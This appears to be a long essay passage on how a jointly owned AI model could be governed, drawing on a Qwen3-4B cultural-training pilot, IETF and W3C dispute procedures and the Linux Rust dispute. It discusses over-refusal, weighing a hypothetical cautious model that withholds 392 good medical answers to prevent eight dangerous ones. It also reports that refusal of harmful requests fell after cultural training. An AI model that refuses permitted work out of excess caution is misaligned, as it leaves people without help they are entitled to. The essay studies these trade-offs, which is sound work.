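That finding appears to come from experiments in *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot*, which the contributor jneums (2026) submitted to Tapestry's repository in June. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model from China. One copy was trained further on Arabic Wikipedia articles about subjects such as religion, law and family, and another on a similar amount of Arabic text about subjects such as weather, sport and mathematics. If only the language mattered, both copies should have changed in the same way.

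Each copy then answered ten questions based on the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, authority and trust in many countries. The answers place a country or a model on two axes that run roughly from −1 to 1. For the open-ended test, the model described what it would do in various situations. Another program compared each answer with a set of possible actions and placed it on the same axes.

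In the fifth run, the copy trained on religion and family ended up 0.080 closer to Egypt than the other copy, a difference of more than seven standard deviations. In the sixth, which used freshly downloaded articles, the difference disappeared. The choice of articles had affected the results more than the experiment had allowed for, so the final run repeated the training on four different samples of articles. The average difference was 0.051, three standard deviations above zero. The copy trained on religion and family moved 0.039 towards Egypt in total, less than the 0.05 that the contributor had set in advance as a pass.

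The effect appeared only in the base model. In the version that had already been post-trained, it disappeared when the articles changed, and in one run refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 88%. In several early runs, telling a model to answer as an Egyptian worked better than training it, and in later runs it worked about as well.

The open-ended results varied too. No copy's behaviour moved in the fifth run, but the base model moved towards Egypt by 0.067 in the tenth, so the evidence is too weak to show that training can't change behaviour. It also comes from one small model, one country and less than a million tokens of encyclopedia articles, which contain little everyday advice. It does show that a survey is a poor test for release. A model could learn to answer that children should obey their parents and still tell a student in Cairo to take a job abroad against her family's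 wishes.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found a similar gap in other models. When users mentioned their country, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet changed how it framed its advice, but its positions on the underlying values stayed almost the same for all twelve countries tested. Its answers were closest to those of people in Northern Europe and English-speaking countries, and on most questions went beyond the range of every population surveyed. Writing to a model in another language did little to close the gap. Models moved closer to a country's values when users explicitly asked for that country's perspective, but were still biased towards the values of a few rich countries.

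Culture also affects safety. In one group of safety datasets, about 10% of the items were ones that reviewers without the right cultural background would probably mark as safe by mistake. So if all ten owners used one set of safety tests written in one country, some communities would get less protection than others.

### What W3C's language review would require

A W3C working group checks specifications for problems with languages, scripts and cultural conventions. The writers of a specification first go through a checklist on subjects such as text direction, sorting and personal names, and then ask for a review. The reviewers publish their comments and mark the ones that need a resolution. W3C expects the writers to resolve these before the specification reaches its later stages.

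W3C also publishes gap analyses for individual languages and scripts. They cover what readers and writers need, whether the standards provide it, whether browsers support it, and how serious each gap is. Khmer, for example, is normally written without spaces between words, so a browser needs another way to decide where a line can end. Publishing these gaps lets a community see that its problem is known and helps a company that wants to contribute see where to start.

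The owners of a model could copy this almost directly for the tokenizer. Before training began, they would publish the token count for every language they planned to support and the share of text that became "unknown". This would cost little, because Serval measured more than a hundred languages without paying for any use of a model. Speakers could then raise problems early, a chance Cambodia missed with Khmer.

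Trials on small models could then check the mixture of training text. The last review would be a release test in each supported language, with questions written by speakers, covering knowledge, refusals and open-ended advice. At Tapestry, the work group on evaluation and certification would be responsible for this test. The AI Alliance says the group's remit includes claims of cultural alignment.

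The owners would also have to decide what happens when a model fails in one language. W3C's writers can usually fix a problem by revising a paragraph, but fixing a model may take weeks of training and may make another language worse. Requiring a model to pass in every language would also block good models by chance. Suppose a model is good enough in all 94 languages of a test like Apertus's, but random variation gives it a 2% chance of failing in each. If those chances were independent, the model would pass in every language only about 15% of the time.

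It would be better to treat most failures as W3C treats its gaps. The owners would release the model, publish the test result, and stop listing the affected language as supported until the model passed in it. They could keep the power to block a release for a few serious cases, such as a model that gives dangerous medical advice in one language but refuses to in the others. Repeating a failed test with new questions would reduce false alarms. However, a small language could remain on the list of known gaps for years, as some scripts have at Unicode. Publishing the gaps would change little unless the owners reserved part of the budget for closing them.

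### Putting users first

Mark Nottingham wrote RFC 8890 in 2020 for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF on the internet's overall design. RFC 8890 argues that the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties, such as network operators or equipment makers. It also asks participants to consult the people a decision affects, and not to put their own convenience first.

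The ten organisations' end users would be patients, students and citizens, most of whom have no vote and may not know who owns the model. Under the principle, the owners would choose a larger vocabulary if it halved the cost for speakers of the ministry's language but made the model slightly more expensive for one of the companies to run. They could apply the principle by requiring every proposal on the tokenizer, data or post-training to name the groups it would help and harm, and by giving those groups time to reply.

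The principle is less helpful when users want different things, as speakers of different languages normally do. RFC 8890 advises against improving the internet for some users in ways that harm others elsewhere. Where a compromise is unavoidable, it asks for careful examination and a written record of the reasons. Engineers can often design a protocol that avoids the conflict, but a fixed vocabulary always leaves some users with fewer tokens than they would like.

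Serval's experiment suggests a reasonable way to apply the advice anyway. The first quarter of French text helped French greatly, so the owners should accept some loss in English to get it. The move from 25% to 75% harmed English more than it helped French, so they should refuse it. Helping the worst-served language first, until each further step harms the others more than it helps that language, would produce much the same answer. But RFC 8890 is advisory, and a working group that ignores it faces no automatic penalty. A similar statement in a model's charter would need somebody with the right to object on behalf of users who aren't members.

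### One compromise or many derivatives?

The owners could try to agree on one finished model with one set of manners and values, or they could share only a base model and let each partner make its own derivative, as the AI Alliance plans for Tapestry.

The best argument for separate derivatives is that some disagreements have no fair compromise. If one community wants a model to discuss religion freely and another wants it to be reserved, an average of the two would probably satisfy neither. The Egyptian experiments also modestly support this plan, since cultural training worked on the base model but not on the finished one.

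Câmara's main objection is that a derivative inherits too much from its base model. The tokenizer is fixed, the base already reflects opinions common in its training text, and the base's licence also applies to the derivative. According to research Câmara cites, a small amount of further training easily changes a model's style but teaches it new facts slowly, and learning them makes the model more likely to invent things. Câmara runs a Brazilian company that builds its own models, and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The objection is mostly right about the tokenizer but too pessimistic about knowledge, because a partner with billions of tokens of its own text can do much more than adjust the style.

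No base model is neutral. Leaving values to the derivative models reduces the number of decisions the partners must make together, but the remaining ones, on the tokenizer and the data mixture, are the hardest to reverse. The partners should spend most of their negotiating time on these two.

Separate derivatives also favour communities that have an organisation to produce one. The computing is fairly cheap: training a 70-billion-weight model on 10 billion more tokens would cost about $5,800, by the same rule of thumb and prices that gave $580,000 for a trillion. Collecting good text, writing examples and testing the result would cost far more, and a language with 50,000 speakers and no ministry may have nobody to do it. Its speakers will use whatever default version the owners release. The owners therefore need at least one shared, finished model that behaves cautiously where communities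 disagree and comes with a clear list of the languages in which someone has tested it.

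## Who can block a decision at the IETF and in the Linux kernel?

At the IETF, anyone may object to a proposal, and one good objection can hold up a document that a hundred people support. In the Linux kernel, a maintainer can refuse a change to their part of the code, but Linus Torvalds can overrule them.

### From draft to standard

Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, a proposal that expires after six months unless its author updates it. Most drafts that become standards go through a working group, a mailing list of people interested in one protocol. Its chairs ask the group whether to adopt the draft. If the group agrees, it takes control of the text and revises it, often for years.

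When the draft seems ready, the chairs hold a working group last call, a final request for objections. An area director, who supervises several working groups, then reviews the draft, and the whole IETF gets at least two weeks to comment. Finally, the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of the area directors and the IETF's chair, votes on it. Most successful drafts become Proposed Standards or Informational RFCs, which are not standards.

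| Stage | Who can hold the draft up | How it can still go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption and working group last call | Anyone whose objection nobody has answered | The author changes the text, or the chairs find that the group has answered the objection |
| IETF-wide last call | Anyone, including people outside the group | The area director and the IESG judge the comments |
| IESG vote | Any one member | The authors resolve the member's concern, or two thirds of the IESG override it |
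| Appeal | Anyone who disagrees with a decision | Work can continue during the appeal |

### How rough consensus works

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014, RFC 7282) gives the fullest account of rough consensus. A chair who asks whether everyone likes option A will always hear complaints, because every engineering choice has drawbacks. Resnick recommends asking whether anyone cannot live with option A, and why. The group then has to examine each reason. It may change the proposal or decide that the problem is real but not worth fixing, but it may not ignore the problem.

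In one of Resnick's examples, 100 people support a protocol and a few object that it will congest the network. Nobody answers the objection, so there is no consensus, even if all 100 supporters write in again to say that the document is ready.

In a second example, about half a dozen experts do all the work in a small group. One expert proposes an elegant new algorithm that runs especially well on that expert's own hardware. The others answer that the existing algorithm is well understood, widely used and good enough, even on that hardware, while a new one carries risks. The chair finds rough consensus for the existing algorithm. The objector then recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, to post messages supporting the new one. The chair asks each of them for information that the group hasn't already considered, and nobody replies. The chair can then rule for the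 five against the hundred, because the group has already answered the only objection.

This protects the group from a company that floods it with employees. But it gives the chair a lot of power, because deciding that the group has answered an objection often settles the dispute. Resnick accepts this and relies on appeals to correct a chair's mistakes.

RFC 7282 is also only advice. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) complained that its draft, by Resnick, proposed fundamental changes while claiming to clarify existing practice. The IETF's older guidelines say that the dominant view should generally prevail, and that 51% is too little for rough consensus while 99% is more than enough. Chairs can therefore cite those guidelines as some support for counting heads.

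### Blocking positions, appeals and delay

An IESG member who finds a serious problem can block a document by entering a position called Discuss. The member has to explain the problem in a way that lets the authors fix it. A member who merely dislikes a document can abstain, as Éric Vyncke did on a draft about digital signatures (*Éric Vyncke's Abstain on draft-ietf-tls-mldsa-04*). If one member refuses to lift a Discuss, the others can call an alternative ballot, in which two thirds of the members who have not recused themselves (ten of 15, for example) can approve the document.

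RFC 2026, the IETF's main rulebook since 1996, sets out the appeals process. Someone who disagrees with a working group's decision complains first to the chairs, then to the area director, then to the IESG, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). The IAB can annul an IESG decision but cannot make the decision itself. The Internet Society's trustees can hear a further appeal only if the complaint is that the rules themselves are unfair.

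Appellants have two months to challenge a decision, and the people hearing the appeal choose their own procedure. Work on the draft does not automatically stop during an appeal. These rules prevent a determined objector from blocking a document forever, although the objector can still take up a lot of other people's time.

Objectors with money at stake may have more reason to use that time. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe studied the IETF from 1993 to 2003, when the internet became commercial and standards took longer to finish. He used participants' email addresses to estimate the commercial interest in each working group, which he called the "suit-to-beard ratio". He compared standards with informational documents, which need less agreement. Standards took longer in groups with more commercial participants, but informational documents did not show the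 same pattern.

The comparison makes it less likely that commercial groups were simply slower at everything. But companies may also have been drawn to the standards that were hardest to write, and the study cannot fully separate that effect from the effect of conflict between companies. It also does not show that the extra time was wasted, since some of it may have gone into finding real faults.

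### The dispute over post-quantum keys

When a browser connects to a website through TLS, the two first agree on a secret key, which they use to encrypt everything they then send. They have usually agreed on the key with elliptic-curve methods such as X25519. A large quantum computer could break those methods, so an attacker could record traffic now and decrypt it once such a computer exists.

ML-KEM, which the US standards institute NIST published in August 2024, is designed to resist quantum computers. Because it is newer than X25519, it could have a weakness that nobody has found. A hybrid uses both methods, so an attacker has to break both. The dispute was over a draft by Deirdre Connolly that specified ML-KEM alone.

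With the common ML-KEM-768, the hybrid makes the browser's part of the exchange less than 3% larger, at 1,216 bytes instead of 1,184. Opponents of the draft saw no reason to give up the extra protection and feared that readers would take any RFC as a recommendation. Supporters answered that some buyers must follow government rules that call for ML-KEM alone and that one method is simpler than two.

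John Mattsson of Ericsson had a more practical reason. Some network equipment drops a connection if its first message does not fit into one packet. The smallest version of ML-KEM takes only 800 bytes, so the message fits. A hybrid using that version would take 832 bytes and also fit, but the IETF had not standardised one, and a widely used release of the OpenSSL encryption software had already shipped without such a hybrid.

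#### The appeals

On 1 April 2025, the TLS working group's chairs asked whether the group should adopt the draft. Of the 30 people who responded, 23 were in favour, six against and one undecided. Connolly, who is also a chair, stood aside, and the other two chairs declared consensus on 15 April. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein objected the same day. One participant asked whether Bernstein wanted his objections to count as a veto (dadrian, 2025, *Re: WG Adoption Call*).

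In June, Bernstein complained to the area directors that the chairs had made errors in both their procedure and their conclusion (Bernstein, *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*, 2025). Paul Wouters, the responsible area director, refused to process the complaint, partly because it contained a passage rejecting the IETF's right to publish modified versions of what people submit. On 1 October, the IESG upheld his refusal without ruling on whether there had been consensus (IESG, *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*, 2025).

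Bernstein appealed again. On 31 October, the IESG (2025) narrowed the case to whether the chairs had been right to declare rough consensus, and asked Wouters to decide. He concluded that they had. In his view, nobody had shown a flaw in ML-KEM, the IETF still allowed the older methods on their own, and publishing an RFC would let the group attach warnings to something companies were already using.

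Bernstein had waited more than six months for this answer, partly because he would not remove the disputed passage. It came from someone who had already sided with the chairs in April. The IAB denied a later appeal in June 2026, but said that Wouters's first account of the adoption call "did not accurately describe the record". Wouters had originally cited 67 responses, more than twice the number of people on his later list. The IAB added that it had not found bad faith and had not overturned the consensus, in a clarification that Wouters (2026) reproduced in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*.

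#### Three last calls

Work on the draft continued during the appeals, and the first working group last call ended in late November 2025. Salowey (2025), in *Re: WG Last Call*, reported for the chairs that the largest number of participants wanted to publish the draft unchanged, a significant number wanted changes, and a few did not want it published at all. The chairs found no consensus and sent the draft back so that Connolly could explain why people might prefer a hybrid. This is close to what Resnick recommends, because objections that the group had not yet addressed held up the most popular option.

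During the second working group last call, in February 2026, Nico, who had argued against adoption, wrote in *Re: WG Last Call* (2026) that wanting a different result on adoption was not a valid reason to hold up publication. For the third, in June, the chairs wrote that the group would either publish a document on standalone ML-KEM or stop discussing the draft (*WG Last Call*, 2026).

Supporters of the hybrid then looked for help outside the group. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, urged readers of a cryptography mailing list to take part before "the vote" closed. Someone replied in the same discussion that the chairs were free to ignore dozens of newcomers. Resnick does not go that far. In his example, the chair asks the newcomers for their reasons before discounting them, and a good objection from a stranger still needs an answer.

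Salowey declared rough consensus on 19 July. The chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with proven expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had reached that figure, Salowey replied that the chairs would release no further analysis. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, thought the decision defensible but criticised the counting. That criticism is fair, because giving a fraction made people want to know whom the chairs had counted. If the chairs decided by weighing arguments, they could instead have listed the main objections and explained how the group had answered each one.

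#### The position in late 2026

The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) opened the draft *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) to comments from the whole IETF on 30 July. By 12 October, according to the draft's status page, the IESG had approved it and it was waiting for an editor. It will become an Informational RFC, and the official list of TLS options will mark standalone ML-KEM with an N, which means the IETF has made no statement about its suitability.

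The hybrid has a higher status. The IESG (2026) approved it as a Proposed Standard in February, and the RFC came out in August. Huitema (2026) pointed out in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that the hybrid is also marked as recommended, so the IETF had already decided which option it preferred.

The opponents failed to stop the document, and the N was already in the draft in 2025. But the final text adds an explanation of what the N means and notes that a hybrid stays secure as long as one of its two methods does. Another participant's comments led to a new warning about weak random numbers. The revisions satisfied some critics, but the cryptographer Tanja Lange wrote in July that the group had addressed none of her concerns. Approval came about 18 months after adoption, which is slow for a nine-page document, but people who wanted standalone ML-KEM could use it throughout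 because it already had identifying numbers and working software.

### One person with the last word

A programmer sends a change to the maintainer of the relevant part of the Linux kernel, who accepts it, asks for improvements or rejects it. Maintainers pass accepted changes up to Torvalds, who decides what goes into each release. The kernel has no last calls and no formal chain of appeals for code.

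Kernel programmers write mostly in C, where memory errors are a common cause of security holes. Rust, a newer language, prevents many of these errors. Torvalds allowed Rust into the kernel as an experiment in 2022, but Rust drivers still need to call existing C code. They do so through bindings, which are pieces of Rust that wrap C functions.

In January 2025, a developer proposed Rust bindings for direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device such as a network card read and write memory without going through the processor. Without common bindings, every Rust driver would need its own. Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the C code for DMA, rejected the proposal. The Rust developers pointed out that the bindings were in a separate directory, and offered to maintain them and fix them whenever the C code changed.

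Hellwig was not persuaded. He argued that a kernel in two languages would be much harder to maintain, compared the spread of a second language to cancer, and said he would do everything he could to stop it. Despite the harsh wording, his worry was reasonable. If a change to the C code broke Rust drivers that many people used, the C maintainer would face pressure to wait for a fix, whatever the Rust developers had promised.

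Hector Martin, who led the project to run Linux on Apple's computers, called on Torvalds to settle the matter and took the argument to social media. Torvalds responded first by criticising the social media campaign. Martin stepped down as a kernel maintainer on 7 February and left the Apple project a week later. Wedson Almeida Filho, a leader of the Rust work, had already resigned in August 2024, saying he was tired of "nontechnical nonsense".

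Torvalds ruled on the bindings on 20 February, telling Hellwig that the change used the DMA code but did not modify it. Hellwig could refuse Rust within his own code and could ignore the bindings, but if he ignored them, he had no say over them. Maintainers had authority over the code they maintained, but not over who could use it. Hellwig stepped down as DMA maintainer later that month, another developer took over, and the bindings went into Linux 6.15 that spring.

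The ruling came about six weeks after the refusal, which was still much faster than the TLS appeals, and it was clear enough to apply to later disputes. But until Torvalds ruled, nobody could be sure what Hellwig's refusal could block, and by then Martin had left. A written rule about maintainers' authority might have prevented some of the damage.

### What makes these systems work

Disputes at the IETF and in the Linux kernel are easier to settle when someone can test the claims. A programmer can measure whether a protocol congests a network or check whether a driver works with the new bindings. Working software, which the IETF calls "running code", often ends an argument that would otherwise go on for months.

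The TLS dispute lasted so long partly because both versions worked, so running code could not settle it. The two sides disagreed about how much to worry about an undiscovered flaw and how readers would interpret an RFC. The Rust dispute was similar, since Hellwig never claimed the bindings would fail. Technical bodies therefore also have disputes about risk and future work, and who decides matters more in these than in disputes that running code can settle.

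At the IETF, chairs and the people who hear appeals judge objections, and a randomly drawn committee chooses many of the senior judges. Participants can accept a ruling they dislike if they believe that the judge understood their objection. The refusal to explain the "7/10" made that harder. Torvalds's authority rests instead on more than three decades of decisions that most kernel developers have been willing to live with, which a new organisation cannot write into its charter.

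People's ability to leave also limits what the judges can do. Nobody has to use an IETF standard, and anyone can maintain their own version of the kernel, although keeping it up to date takes a lot of work. A judge who repeatedly ignores good objections may end up with nobody to govern. Someone who loses an argument but can still use their preferred option also has less reason to keep objecting.

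### A dispute over what a model refuses

Suppose the university and the company from the earlier example disagree about how the model should handle questions about medicine doses. They test two versions of the model on 1,000 such questions. The permissive version answers all of them, and 15 of its answers are dangerously wrong. The cautious version refuses 400, and seven of its 600 answers are dangerously wrong. The refusals prevented eight dangerous answers but also withheld 392 good ones, or 49 for each dangerous one.

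Both sides might accept these figures and still disagree. The company could think that preventing one error does not justify leaving 49 patients or nurses without help, while the university could think that it does. Better tests would make the figure of 49 more accurate, but the owners would still have to judge whether it was too high.

Rough consensus would help with part of this. A chair could ask the university which harms it expects and ask the company who needs the answers. If most of the errors turn out to involve children's doses, the model could refuse those questions and answer the rest. The rule against counting heads would also stop the company from winning by bringing in 100 of its customers. But if the two still disagree about the risk, a chair who declares that the group has "answered" the university's objection is choosing the company's values over the university's.

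The owners could reduce that problem by agreeing on a limit before they see any results. IETF chairs can check a proposal against a group's charter or its published requirements. Similarly, a model's charter could allow, for example, no more than ten dangerous answers per 1,000 questions. The permissive version would then fail and the cautious one would pass. The owners would still have to argue about the limit, but before anyone had built a product that depended on it.

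The owners could also copy the outcome of the TLS dispute and release both versions, recommending the cautious one as the default and labelling the permissive one for clinical use. The label would need to be prominent, because a hospital's purchasing department could easily see the owners' name on the permissive version and assume they recommended it.

Torvalds's ruling suggests that the university could control the medical tests for the shared version but have no say over a derivative that the company makes from its own copy. This limit is harder to apply within the shared version. The Rust bindings were in their own directory, so Hellwig could ignore them, but training a model to answer medical questions changes weights that it also uses for other subjects. If the company's training was supposed to change only answers about doses but also made the model less cautious about self-harm, the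 university would have a legitimate objection.

Some of the owners' other disputes call for bargaining, which Resnick rejects. He warns against "horse-trading", in which two people each drop a valid objection to the other's proposal, because the finished product then has both faults. His warning makes sense for a security flaw or a dangerous answer. But if one ministry gives up some of its training text in return for more tests in its language, neither side has hidden a fault, and both may be better off.

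While the IETF debates a new option, people can keep using the old ones. A shared model has to respond somehow when a patient asks about a dose, even if its owners have not agreed how. Delay favours the owners who prefer the existing behaviour, and for the first release there is no existing behaviour to keep. The owners would need to agree in advance on a deadline and on how the model should respond until they decide.

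## How does the W3C settle a member's formal objection?

W3C already has rules for much of what the ten owners would need, including deadlines and the choice of judges. Its staff first try to settle a formal objection. If they fail, the objection goes to the W3C Council, a panel of about 20 people that must publish its reasons. Before the Council became part of W3C's rules in 2023, Tim Berners-Lee had the power to rule on objections as Director. W3C's two best-known disputes, over copy protection for video and over digital identity, both ended with a Director's ruling.

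### From objection to ruling

The W3C defines consensus as substantial support with no sustained objection, which is stricter than the IETF's rough consensus. But a chair who thinks the group has properly considered the dissenters' concerns can record a decision and move on. The dissenters can then file a formal objection.

The rules W3C adopted in November 2023 let anyone object to almost any decision, even someone with no connection to a member (W3C, 2023). The objection must identify the decision, summarise the issue and give reasons. It should also propose a change that would satisfy the objector, though the proposal can be vague. A specification can't advance until W3C has dealt with the objections to it, so a single objector can delay a specification but can't stop it.

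The staff interview both sides and look for a compromise. If they don't find one, they write the Council a report, which may include a recommendation. In one such report, Lafon (2024) recommended overruling an objection in which the objector asked for suggestions on legislation. He made no recommendation on another objection, which was based on the view that only advertising and the processing of users' data could pay for content. According to W3C's guide, a vague claim such as "this is bad for privacy" is not enough, because the Council will not do an objector's research.

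The Council combines the Advisory Board, which advises on strategy and rules, with the Technical Architecture Group, which looks after the web's overall design. W3C's members elect the whole board and most of the architecture group. Before each case, anyone in the W3C community can contribute to a list of possible reasons to exclude each potential judge. The potential judges see this list and then vote separately on whether to dismiss each person. A simple majority is enough, and nobody votes on their own dismissal. Judges can give up their seats for a strong reason, such as an employer's ban, but not just because they have an interest in the case.

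The Council can try once more for a compromise. Otherwise it upholds or overrules the objection, unanimously if possible and by majority vote if not. If two judges from the same organisation vote the same way, their votes count as one. The discussions are confidential, partly to protect judges from retaliation, according to W3C's *Minutes* (2025). But the published report must name the judges who took part, explain the decision and include any minority opinion. It should also address every argument in the objection, which is much more than the IETF's chairs offered in the TLS dispute.

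If the Council upholds an objection, the original decision no longer stands, and the group that made it, not the Council, has to write a new proposal.

A member can appeal the Council's ruling within three weeks. If 5% of members support the appeal (17 members at the start of 2026), the whole membership votes.

The W3C revised these rules with effect from 18 August 2025 (W3C, 2025). An appeal now needs a larger majority when turnout is low. A Council should be in place within 90 days of the objection, and if it isn't, the chairs of the two bodies can finish forming it. The judges can skip the full procedure and adopt the staff's recommendation if at least 80% vote for it and nobody votes against it (PPC Land, 2025). Members of the board or the architecture group can no longer vote on objections to their own group's proposals, although they can join the discussion (Le Hegaret, 2025, *Process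 CG Update*).

The same revision added a comment period of at least 28 days for a new working group's plans, before the members review them. Daoust (2025) explained in *Process 2025* that W3C wanted to avoid "bad surprises" from late comments, after everyone else has agreed.

### Why W3C gave up a single judge

W3C's rules made the Director its lead technical architect and the tie-breaker in appeals (W3C, 2001). In *My Formal Objection to WAI-ARIA*, van Kesteren (2011) wrote that someone appointed by the Director, Tim Berners-Lee, usually decided instead and typically sided with the working group.

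W3C was preparing to become an independent non-profit in 2023, and it could not depend on its founder's authority if it was to outlast him. An official update that Seltzer (2021) forwarded called the change important for "long-term community governance and organizational transparency".

W3C (2023) explained why it had rejected the alternatives. It doubted that it could find a new Director able and respected enough to hold power over a much larger organisation than the one Berners-Lee founded. Three paid directors would need an income that didn't compromise their independence. Staff lacked the founder's legitimacy and might favour the members who paid the most. A vote of all members would turn every objection into a political campaign.

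The decision not to let judges withdraw from a case is more debatable. W3C argued that the most scrupulous people would withdraw most often, leaving the less scrupulous to decide. Defining who is involved in a dispute is also hard when a company has thousands of employees. W3C reported that during its trials of the Council, judges with a stake in a case explained their views without pushing the others towards them. An objector who loses has little reason to be reassured by W3C's account of its own trials. At a meeting in March 2023, one participant warned that the arrangement could make the Council look biased (W3C (2023)).

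### Encrypted Media Extensions

Film studios and streaming services use digital rights management (DRM), software that restricts what people can do with a video, to prevent copying. Viewers used to need a browser plug-in to watch protected videos. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) gives browsers a standard way to play them. A website sends an encrypted film, the browser uses EME to request a key, and a separate module decrypts the film as it plays. The module is not part of the standard, and its maker can keep the code secret.

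The objections were mostly about what people could legally do with that module. In the United States and many other countries, bypassing DRM can be illegal even if nobody copies the film. A researcher looking for security holes or a programmer adapting videos for people with disabilities might have to bypass it. The Ethereum Foundation, whose staff do security research, published its formal objection in August 2017 (Pitts (2017), in *Statement Objecting To EME as a W3C Recommendation*). The Free Software Foundation objected to DRM more generally, because it takes away users' control of their own computers (LWN (2017)).

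The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, proposed a compromise. EME could go ahead if members signed a covenant not to use these laws against people who bypassed DRM for legitimate purposes such as security research. W3C members already made a similar promise about their patents.

EME's supporters assumed that studios would keep using DRM whatever the W3C did (Copyright and Technology, *W3C Approves Encrypted Media Extensions as Web Standard*, 2017). If browsers couldn't play protected films, people would watch them in separate apps, which could have much more access to their devices. Berners-Lee called EME "a better alternative for users than other platforms", citing security, privacy and accessibility (InfoQ, 2017). He also argued that a universal web needs room for both free and paid content, and that producers who had spent heavily on a film were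 understandably unwilling to release it without protection (W3C). A common standard would let the same video play in different browsers. Hundreds of millions of people already used EME through services such as Netflix, so withholding the standard wouldn't have spared them from DRM.

This is a strong case for publishing EME but a weaker one against the covenant. Members could have promised not to sue researchers and still protected their films from copying. The best reply is that companies unwilling to sign could have developed EME elsewhere, leaving W3C with no influence over its security or privacy. EFF's bargaining power depended on how much those companies wanted W3C's approval, and they were already using EME without it.

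On 6 July 2017, Berners-Lee approved EME. He had overruled the objections or decided to take no further action on them, according to Boing Boing's *EFF has appealed the W3C's decision to make DRM for the web* (2017). EFF appealed, arguing that W3C had never asked its members about the covenant (EFF, 2017). The appeal needed support from 5% of the 475 members, or 24 organisations, and got it. In the vote that followed, 108 members supported the ruling, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained, according to W3C. Supporters made up 65% of those who voted for or against, and turnout was about 39%. But members could vote only on whether to approve Berners-Lee's decision, so those who wanted EME with a covenant had no way to vote for it.

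W3C published EME on 18 September, and EFF resigned the same day. EFF also criticised W3C for keeping each member's vote confidential by default (Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017)). W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, called the debate "one of the most divisive" in W3C's history (Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a "Recommendation or Web Standard"*).

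### Decentralized Identifiers

The next big dispute was over a standard for Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs), and the objectors were companies that W3C hoped would use the standard in their products. A DID is a kind of address for a person, organisation or thing, and it doesn't depend on a central registry. W3C (2022) compared the development of DIDs to that of mobile phone numbers, which people can now keep when they change provider. The main specification, DID Core, defines the format of the identifiers. Separate "methods" define how to create and look up a DID, and developers had registered about 112 methods by 2022.

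Forty members supported publishing DID Core, and Google, Apple and Mozilla filed formal objections, according to a letter that Hardman quoted on a W3C mailing list. Google and Mozilla argued that the specification was not enough to make products work together. A programmer could do everything DID Core required and still be unable to look up someone else's identifier, because W3C had not standardised any of the methods. Two simple methods worked across different programs, but they didn't use every part of DID Core. Google wanted the working group to choose and standardise some good methods.

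Supporters pointed to the goals in the group's charter and to the two independent implementations of each feature. They also complained that the three companies had rarely taken part in the group and had objected only at the end (Biometric Update). That complaint is only partly fair to Mozilla, which objected in writing when members reviewed the charter in 2019 but said it lacked the time to argue the case formally. Google did not respond to that review, and Apple abstained.

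The staff's draft report compared DID Core to the standard for web addresses, which also leaves the details of each type of address to other documents. Google replied that the staff were comparing 112 DID methods with the 346 types of address registered almost 30 years after the first standard, whereas only about 15 existed or were planned at the start. Le Hegaret (2022), in *Report for the DiD Formal Objections*, agreed to correct this and to add several of Google's other points as an addendum, so both sides had a better account of the dispute before anyone ruled on it.

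W3C first planned to test its new Council on the case, but the letter Hardman quoted complained that Google, Apple and Mozilla could then help to judge their own objections. The decision stayed with the Director. On 30 June 2022, more than nine months after the objections, W3C announced that he had overruled them after considering input from the objectors, the working group and the Technical Architecture Group (W3C's *Disposition of comments and Director's decision on DiD 1.0* (2022)). Ralph Swick signed the ruling on behalf of Berners-Lee. The group had shown that its format worked, and it was told in the ruling to produce standard methods in its next period of work. The objectors were therefore right that standard methods were missing, but they didn't convince the Director that DID Core had to wait for them.

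A W3C Recommendation advises software makers to implement a technology, as Redmond Magazine's *Decentralized Identifiers Finalized as W3C Recommendation* (2022) explains, but it doesn't oblige them to, so Google, Apple and Mozilla could lose the case and still leave DIDs out of their browsers. The ruling gave everyone else a stable text and a royalty-free patent licence, which was useful because apps can look up DIDs without a browser. The social network Bluesky, for example, gives every account a DID, but it mostly uses a method the company developed itself, which supports Google's point about the missing standards. In August 2026, the W3C was still working on a common way to look up DIDs (PPC Land, 2026).

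A formal objection matters even less if the companies that must implement a standard also write it. WHATWG, the browser makers' separate group for HTML, had an objection procedure, but a Microsoft representative wrote in 2019 that nobody had ever used it (Jaffe).

### What the Councils have decided

W3C's index lists ten Councils under the formal rules, the most recent of which reported in June 2026.

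| Outcome | Councils | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Objection upheld | 1 | Marking the Vibration API as obsolete |
| Objections overruled | 5 | Digital Credentials, Privacy Principles, Ethical Web Principles, and the charters of two working groups |
| Staff recommendation adopted by the short procedure | 3 | W3C's Vision, and the charters of two working groups |
| Decision passed to the chief executive | 1 | Charter of an advertising technology group |

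The only successful objection kept W3C from declaring the Vibration API, a standard that lets a web page make a phone vibrate, obsolete. In the most recent case, the objector opposed a specification for digital credentials because it depends on an ISO standard. W3C's guidance is to prefer references that are "available on the Web at no cost and without limitation". The staff considered the exception justified, and the Council agreed (W3C (2026)).

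The index shows one success in ten, but it leaves out objections that the staff settled earlier. Objectors can also get changes without winning their case. A trial Council that reported in 2023 suggested a change to the plans of the group responsible for video subtitles. The group accepted it and Apple withdrew its objection, but Mozilla thought the change was insufficient (W3C's *Council Report on the Formal Objections Against the Timed Text Working Charter* (2023)).

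More worryingly, three of the ten cases concerned documents from the two bodies whose members sit on the Council. The architecture group produced the Privacy Principles and the Ethical Web Principles, and the Advisory Board produced the Vision. The objectors lost all three cases. Their arguments may have been weak, but until August 2025 the rules let people vote on objections to their own group's work, and W3C was right to change that.

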